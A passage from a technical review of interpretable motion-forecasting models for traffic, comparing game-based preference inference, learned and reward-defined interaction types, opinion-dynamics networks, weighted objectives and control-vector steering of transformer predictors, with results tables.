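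A motion forecaster could copy this design, with preferences that people can inspect and an open channel for everything else, but the penalty requires the true values of the concepts during training. Researchers could supply these for simulated drivers but not for real ones, so with real drivers nothing would stop the forecaster from relying on the open channel instead of the preferences. Users would also need to know what the channel was doing. The preferences may still explain the forecast if the channel only smooths a trajectory, but not if it determines who goes first.

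### What people have done with inferred preferences

Nobody appears to have run a user study of a model that infers preferences and then solves a game. The evidence that people can use the inferred values comes from researchers working with their own models. The rules in TGL-DP, for example, show that experts can reduce errors by correcting a named parameter, but those rules also made a driver's desired speed depend on the predicted outcome.

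Bewley and Lecue describe in detail how they found a fault by reading a reward. In one of their tasks, a car must reach a randomly placed goal. After training on the judgements of 62 people, the car sometimes drove straight ahead when the goal was behind it. The table shows the reward tree's eight leaves. The corridor is a strip about 3.3 units wide around the line on which the car starts, and the angle is the goal's direction relative to the car's heading, in radians.

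| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | 0.61 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.05 |
| Further away, above the corridor | −0.57 |
| Further away, below the corridor | −0.46 |
| Further away, in the corridor, angle 2.18 or more | 0.25 |
| Further away, in the corridor, angle below −2.15 | 0.15 |
| Further away, in the corridor, angle from −2.15 to −0.68 | −0.41 |
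| Further away, in the corridor, angle from −0.68 to 2.18 | −0.05 |

The tree sensibly rewards being close to the goal, but it also penalises leaving the corridor and rewards facing away from the goal. As a result, a complete failure can earn almost as much reward as a success. In one late episode, the car spent all 200 steps in the corridor with the goal behind it and collected about 200 × 0.254 = 51. In another, it spent 104 steps at the goal and collected about 63.

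Bewley and Lecue traced the fault to the recordings. The car always started facing right, which made it easier to reach goals on the right, so most successful trajectories stayed in the corridor. The method wrongly inferred that the judges wanted something that successful trajectories had in common. Traffic recordings could cause the same mistake if, for instance, the road layout made most successful merges happen at similar speeds.

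This is good evidence that a short tree can help its designers diagnose a fault they have already seen in the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that other people could do the same. The 62 participants compared trajectories, rated their own expertise and ranked the tasks by difficulty, but Bewley and Lecue did not ask them to read a tree or predict what an agent trained on it would do.

Inspection can also raise false alarms. In the video game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that a learned reward depended mainly on the score display. When they removed the display, the reward became much noisier, but an agent trained on it performed somewhat comparably. Their tools could show that a reward had changed, but not whether behaviour would change.

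Reading a game's parameters is not enough to anticipate its forecast. Even in the two-car speed example, few people could work out in their heads how changing one driver's desired speed affects both cars, and a seven-second merge with six kinds of penalty is far harder. Someone could instead change the value and rerun the solver, which is an advantage over a predictor that has no such value. But the result shows how the model responds, and real drivers may respond differently.

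A user study could test these abilities directly. Participants would pick out the wrong forecasts from a set and predict how each forecast would change without one of the cars. One group would see only the forecasts, a second would also see the inferred preferences, and a third would see the forecasts with preferences from unrelated scenes. The third group would show whether familiar labels such as "desired speed" make people more accurate or only more confident.

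### The price in accuracy

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An added explanation cannot match the opaque model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation alone. Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. More generally, she argued that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

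With preference models, too, many explanations fit the recorded behaviour equally well, and a short, readable one isn't necessarily true. This is a problem for anyone who reads the model's parameters as facts about drivers. It doesn't undermine Rudin's argument, which concerns understanding what a model computes.

One reply to Rudin is that accuracy does suffer when the inputs are raw signals, such as images, and the available concepts don't cover everything relevant. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird models differed by almost 26 percentage points in accuracy for this reason. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites user studies as evidence that people strongly dislike losing accuracy, even in exchange for more interpretability.

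Another possible reply is that a model designed to be interpretable still needs inspection from outside. The concept models of Mahinpei and colleagues had clear labels, but one could not take them at face value. Michaud and colleagues found the grid shortcut with the kind of after-the-fact tools that Rudin distrusts. But their experience partly supports her, because the saliency map showed only which image mattered, and they had to construct special inputs to find out what the network did with it.

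In most of the direct comparisons described earlier, game layers did not make forecasts less accurate. Their main measured drawback is that they take longer to run. An engineer investigating a crash can wait for a slower model and may benefit from having parameters to vary. But when a car has to brake within half a second, the forecast must be fast and accurate, and no one has time to inspect the model's weights.

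However, in the models compared, information could bypass the preferences. If TGL had to derive the merging order from the inferred preferences alone, or if Diehl and colleagues' solver had to run to equilibrium without predicted goals, the forecasts would be easier to trace to what the drivers supposedly want. They might also be less accurate, and neither paper's main results show by how much.

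## Interpretable predictors that do not solve a game

Forecasts can be interpretable even if the predictor doesn't solve a game. Some predictors sort the interactions between agents into learned types, and others weigh objectives that people have already defined. Researchers can also inspect an end-to-end predictor after training it. None of these approaches computes an equilibrium between self-interested agents, so they avoid the solver's run time.

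### Learned types of interaction

Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, train a network to sort the relationships between agents into a few types without any labels. Their method, NRI, is a variational autoencoder. The encoder reads all the trajectories in a recording and outputs, for every ordered pair of agents, a probability for each type. The decoder then predicts agent j's next state:

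x_j(t + 1) ≈ x_j(t) + g(Σᵢ f_z(xᵢ(t), x_j(t))).

Here z is the type of the link from agent i to agent j, each type has its own network f, and g is a network that combines the influences on j. Over a single time step, agents barely affect each other, so a decoder could ignore the types and still predict well. Kipf and colleagues discourage this by giving each type a separate network and by training on predictions ten steps ahead.

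In simulations of five objects, NRI identified 99.9 per cent of the links correctly when springs joined some of the objects, 96.0 per cent for coupled oscillators and 82.1 per cent for charged particles. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. With ten objects, the figures fell to 98.4, 75.7 and 70.8 per cent. The link types also improved prediction. For springs, the squared error after 20 steps was about 300 times smaller than that of the same decoder without link types.

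However, a model can forecast well even when some of the types it infers are wrong. For charged particles, NRI got 18 per cent of the links wrong, yet its error one step ahead was within about 1 per cent of that of a decoder given the true links. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles hardly influence each other, so a mistake about their link barely affects the forecast. For the same reason, the weight that drivers put on avoiding each other is hard to estimate while their cars are far apart.

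The types also have no names. Kipf and colleagues trained NRI with two types on 10,000 short recordings of a basketball move in which one player blocks a defender to free the player with the ball. One type mostly linked the ball and its handler to everyone else, and the other mostly linked the remaining three players. The division is sensible, but people had to identify it by looking at where each type occurred, and the forecasts were no better than those of a model without types. *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (2019) adds that the number of types needed grows exponentially with the number of independent interactions that can occur at once, so three interactions that are each present or absent need eight types.

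### Types defined by rewards

Tang, Srishankar and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded Relational Inference*, give the types their meaning in advance. Their method, GRI, keeps NRI's encoder but attaches a reward function to each type. Vehicle j's reward is

r_j = r_own(x_j, a_j) + Σᵢ r_z(xᵢ, aᵢ, x_j, a_j),

where z is again the type of the link from i to j, and can be "none", "follow", "yield" or "cut in". Experts write the form of each reward. The reward for yielding, for example, combines a penalty based on a suggested gap with a penalty for getting too close, and the reward for cutting in uses the same two penalties with the vehicles' roles swapped. Adversarial IRL learns the weights, which always exceed 1 so that the model cannot switch off a feature that defines a type.

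Tang and colleagues tested GRI on simulated vehicles whose true types they knew. The table gives the share of links each method classified correctly and its position error along the road.

| Method | Links correct, car following | Error, car following | Links correct, lane change | Error, lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRI | 100% | 0.24 m | 99.95% | 0.53 m |
| NRI | 66.7% | 0.05 m | 55.9% | 0.11 m |
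| Policy given the true types | – | 0.04 m | – | 0.06 m |

GRI identified the link types almost perfectly, but its position errors were about five times NRI's. NRI was worse at classification than it appears from its scores. Only two of the six directed links in the car-following scene are "follow", so labelling every link "none" would also score 66.7 per cent. The comparison favours GRI in one respect, because the simulated experts maximised rewards of the form GRI assumes.

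The rewards also helped in unfamiliar situations. When Tang and colleagues changed the vehicles' starting states, GRI still produced recognisable yielding and cutting in, but NRI and the policy trained with the true types did not. A policy that only imitates examples labelled "yield" may not learn how to yield from other starting states, whereas a reward defines yielding for any starting state.

GRI avoids a game by assuming that all the vehicles cooperate to maximise their total reward. Tang and colleagues accept that this is not always valid in traffic, but they assume it because it makes training much simpler. The assumption can distort the inferred weights. In the two-car speed example, self-interested drivers with a weight of k = 1 on their shared preference end up 2.67 m/s apart. The total reward counts that preference twice, once for each driver, so an analyst who assumed cooperation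 would infer k = 0.5 from the same speeds.

An interaction type also gives less information about a driver than a preference does. "Yields to car A" describes what the driver of car B does in one encounter, but that driver may have wanted to go first and found no room. Real motorway recordings have no true types to compare with, so Tang and colleagues used graphs that people had drawn after studying the scenes. They caution that such a graph is only one way to interpret a scene, and that a model's output could differ from it and still make sense.

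### Preferences that follow an opinion equation

Yang, Leonard and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior-Inspired Neural Networks for Relational Inference*, replace the single type per pair with numbers that they call preferences. Each agent i has a preference z_ij for each of several latent categories j, positive or negative, and the preferences change according to an equation from research on how groups form opinions:

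dz_ij/dt = −d_ij z_ij + tanh(uᵢ[α_ij z_ij + Σₖ cᵢₖ zₖⱼ + Σₗ oⱼₗ zᵢₗ + ΣₖΣₗ cᵢₖ oⱼₗ zₖₗ]) + b_ij.

The first term makes a preference fade at a rate d_ij. The brackets contain the agent's existing preference, other agents' preferences for the same category, the agent's preferences for other categories, and other agents' preferences for other categories. cᵢₖ sets how strongly agent k influences agent i, and oⱼₗ sets how categories j and l are related. The attention uᵢ scales everything in the brackets, and b_ij is an input from the environment.

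The equation lets an agent commit to one side quickly. Take one agent and one category, with d and α equal to 1 and no input, so that dz/dt = −z + tanh(uz). If u is at most 1, any preference z fades to zero. If u = 2, zero is unstable and the preference settles near 0.96 or −0.96; a tiny input determines which. Two drivers hesitating over who goes first could break the deadlock in a similar way.

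The network, BINN, encodes the agents' current positions and velocities as preferences, uses the equation to compute how the preferences change over time, and decodes the results into future positions and velocities. The table gives its mean squared errors, in thousandths, on three simulated data sets. BINN+ is a version in which closer agents influence each other more, and dNRI is a later version of NRI whose types can change over time.

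| Model | Masses on springs | Oscillators | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BINN | 0.288 | 4.52 | 21.6 |
| BINN+ | 0.288 | 4.52 | 12.0 |
| NRI | 3.73 | 8.20 | 84.9 |
| dNRI | 4.86 | 6.41 | 40.0 |

BINN had lower errors than both relational models on every data set. For pedestrians, adding the assumption about distance reduced BINN's error by a further 44 per cent, so some of BINN+'s advantage came from knowledge that Yang and colleagues supplied.

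The "preferences" are not preferences in the sense used for games. One pendulum had two preference categories, which Yang and colleagues interpret as desires to move clockwise and anticlockwise. Their values always had opposite signs and switched when the pendulum changed direction. A pendulum has no desires, so these numbers can only describe its motion. Training encourages this, because one part of the loss requires the decoder to recover the agents' present positions and velocities from their preferences.

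The same is true of the pedestrians, whose four categories corresponded to moving left, right, down and up. If a pedestrian stepped left to avoid someone, the model would presumably infer a strong preference for left, even if the pedestrian wanted to go straight on. A reward function would, in principle, separate where the pedestrian wanted to go from what was in the way, because it also assigns values to movements that the pedestrian did not make. The damping and attention parameters are closer to lasting traits, but the encoders estimate only preferences and environmental inputs from each new scene.

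The representation is still useful. The learned link between the pendulum's two categories was negative in both directions (−1.29 and −0.91), which suggested that one category would be enough. A model with one category predicted almost as well, with an error of 1.99 × 10⁻³ instead of 1.97 × 10⁻³. The input b also provides a way to control the motion. In two illustrated trajectories that began with nearly neutral preferences, a negative input led to clockwise motion and a positive one to anticlockwise motion.

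### Weights on objectives that are already known

Inference becomes easier if someone has already defined what agents may care about, so that only the weights are unknown. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent maximises ω · Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ lists the rewards for each objective at time t and ω lists the weights. They infer ω in three steps:

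1. They train a simulated agent that takes ω as an input and can therefore act on any weights.
2. They let it act on many sampled weights and record its total reward for each objective, adding noise to 75 per cent of the records to imitate imperfect behaviour.
3. They train a second network to recover the weights from those totals.

Like TGL's preference revelation net, the second network estimates preferences in a single pass. But it learns from the agents' true preference weights, which are known because the agents are simulated. Its estimates for people would be right only if people traded off the objectives as the simulated agents do.

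In one test, an agent chooses between ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. The method's estimates fell in the correct range for all ten, while those of two earlier methods did so for eight or nine. However, the range can be wide. An agent that fetches the most distant treasure may put any weight between 0.51 and 1 on treasure, and the network estimated 0.75. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to return the average of the weights that fit, so its estimate depends on how often each weight occurred in training and doesn't show that other weights also fit.

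In a harder test, a second agent collected only red items, and the first agent could care about the second one's success. Lu and colleagues gave a cooperative first agent a weight of 0.30 on collecting red items itself, but the method estimated 0.07 from optimal behaviour. Its estimates for this agent were almost the same as for a "generous" one with a true weight of 0.11. A separate flag represented whether the first agent wanted the second to succeed or fail, and the reported estimates give only the sizes of the weights. In a companion paper, *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, Lu (2023) plans to let one learning agent infer another's preferences but reports no such experiment.

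In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also learn what each objective means. Their objectives are human values such as sustainability or comfort. They first learn a reward function for each value from comparisons between trajectories, then use maximum entropy IRL to find the weights in an agent's weighted sum of these rewards.

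This works only if someone lists the relevant values and everyone in the group understands them in roughly the same way. Experts must also judge how much better one trajectory serves a value than another, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that ratings on a scale could approximate these judgements. The agents must choose mainly by these values and combine them with non-negative weights.

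The weights also depend on the units. In an example from the paper, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. An agent that gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability still takes the slower motorway, because the motorway totals −5.4 and the city route −5.6, though someone who read only the weights might expect it to take the city route.

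In a simulated fire with two values, the method recovered weights of 0.2 and 0.8 almost exactly, as 0.201 and 0.800. In the other test, simulated drivers chose routes through 714 road segments based on Shanghai. One driver's weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The method estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet it predicted the driver's routes exactly. Fast roads also used less fuel, so a driver who cared only about time chose much the same routes as one who also cared about the environment.

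The wrong weights ranked random pairs of routes correctly 95 per cent of the time, so they would do little harm on the same roads. The errors could matter more for vehicles that use less energy on slow roads, because saving time and saving energy would then require different routes. Both methods were tested only on simulated agents. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that a neural network could combine the values more flexibly than a weighted sum, but would be much harder to interpret.

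### Reading and steering an end-to-end predictor

Even an end-to-end predictor may become partly interpretable in training. Attention weights are the most obvious place to look for meaning, because they show how heavily the network weights each road user. Tang and colleagues object that attention doesn't reveal how one car affects another. When one car cuts in and another yields, each is important to the other, but in different ways. They also cite evidence that a model doesn't always attend strongly to the objects that influence its actions.

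In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) look for interpretable features in the hidden states of three motion transformers. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. They first train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a feature from a hidden state without affecting the network. The probes classified speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user with high accuracy. This is not very surprising, since the networks receive past motion as input, and a probe can find information that the network never uses.

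The second step therefore changes the hidden states. Taş and Wagner compute the differences between hidden states from fast and slow examples, then use principal component analysis to find the main direction in which they differ. Adding a multiple of this direction, called a control vector, to the hidden states should make the forecast faster or slower. They also refine the control vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state using only a few active features.

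Steering worked as intended on the Waymo data. For changes of up to 50 per cent, forecast speed varied almost linearly with the strength of the control vector, with an R² of 0.969, or 0.984 after refinement, where 1 is a perfect fit. A setting of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50 per cent. In one example, a higher speed also changed the car's predicted route so that it still followed the lanes.

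On another data set, Argoverse 2, the R² was only 0.275. The probe's accuracy for speed was also lower, 0.753 instead of 0.945. Taş and Wagner conclude that precise steering requires features that are clearly separated in the hidden states, though this comparison covers only two trained models.

The vectors also do not act as independent controls. The angle between the speed and acceleration vectors was 11.5 degrees, and the angle between the speed vector and the one that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle was 10.9 degrees. Refinement made both angles even smaller. Unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually close to 90 degrees apart. An engineer who raises a pedestrian's speed may therefore also be making the network treat the pedestrian more like a car. Taş and Wagner regard the similarity as natural, because vehicles are faster than pedestrians.

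Steering can also correct forecasts. Taş and Wagner halved the future speeds in a set of recordings, as if everyone were driving more cautiously, and the average error of the best forecast rose to 3.27 metres. A control vector set to −50 reduced it to 1.17 metres without retraining. Settings of −30 and −70 gave 1.69 and 1.81 metres, so even a rough correction helped. However, Taş and Wagner knew how much the speeds had changed, and on a real road they would have to estimate it.

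Other work covers relationships between objects as well as their motion. *GraphPilot* (2025) trains a driving model based on a language model with graphs of how objects in the scene relate. After this training, probes found spatial and interaction relations more easily in the model's hidden states, even when it ran without the graphs. *GRAVA* (2026) describes a model that writes out the relevant objects, their interactions and its decision before it outputs a planned action. Passengers could read this text far more easily than a list of weights. One could test whether the action depends on the text by changing "the van is merging" to "the van is staying in its lane" and checking whether the plan changes, much like swapping preferences between scenes in a game-based model.

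### What a user can read, change and check

The approaches differ in how directly someone can check the quantities they expose.

| Approach | What a user can read | Effect of changing it | What one could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with preference parameters | desired speeds and weights | the solver recomputes everyone's movements | drivers' wishes, which recordings don't contain |
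| NRI | an unnamed type for each pair | a different network computes the influence | nothing, until people name the types |
| GRI | follow, yield or cut in | the policy produces a different behaviour | people's descriptions of the scene |
| BINN | strength of each latent preference | the predicted motion changes | direction of movement |
| Weights on known objectives | importance of each objective | a planner finds a new best route | choices where the objectives conflict |
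| Control vectors | speed, acceleration, direction, type of road user | the forecast shifts | measured motion |

Speed and direction are easy to check because they describe what an agent did. Preferences are harder to check, but could be more useful, because they also concern what the agent would do in other circumstances. A control vector can lower the speed in a forecast, but it can't show whether the driver is slow by choice or because of the car in front.

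The difference shows when an engineer asks what car 1 would do without car 2. The engineer can delete car 2 from any predictor's input and run it again, but car 1's recorded past still contains its reactions to car 2. An end-to-end predictor may therefore treat a driver who braked for someone as a driver who likes to go slowly. GRI allows a cleaner edit: the engineer can infer the links from the full scene, then set the link from car 2 to "none". A game allows the same kind of edit. In the two-car speed example, keeping driver 1's inferred desired speed of 30 m/s and removing the shared term lowers the forecast from 31.33 to 30 m/s.

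That answer is right only if the model has correctly separated driver 1's desired speed from their reaction to car 2. Recordings of similar drivers on an empty road could test this, and could also test GRI and an end-to-end predictor. Taş and Wagner's slowed-down recordings are the closest to such a test, but they contain no drivers who actually behaved differently.
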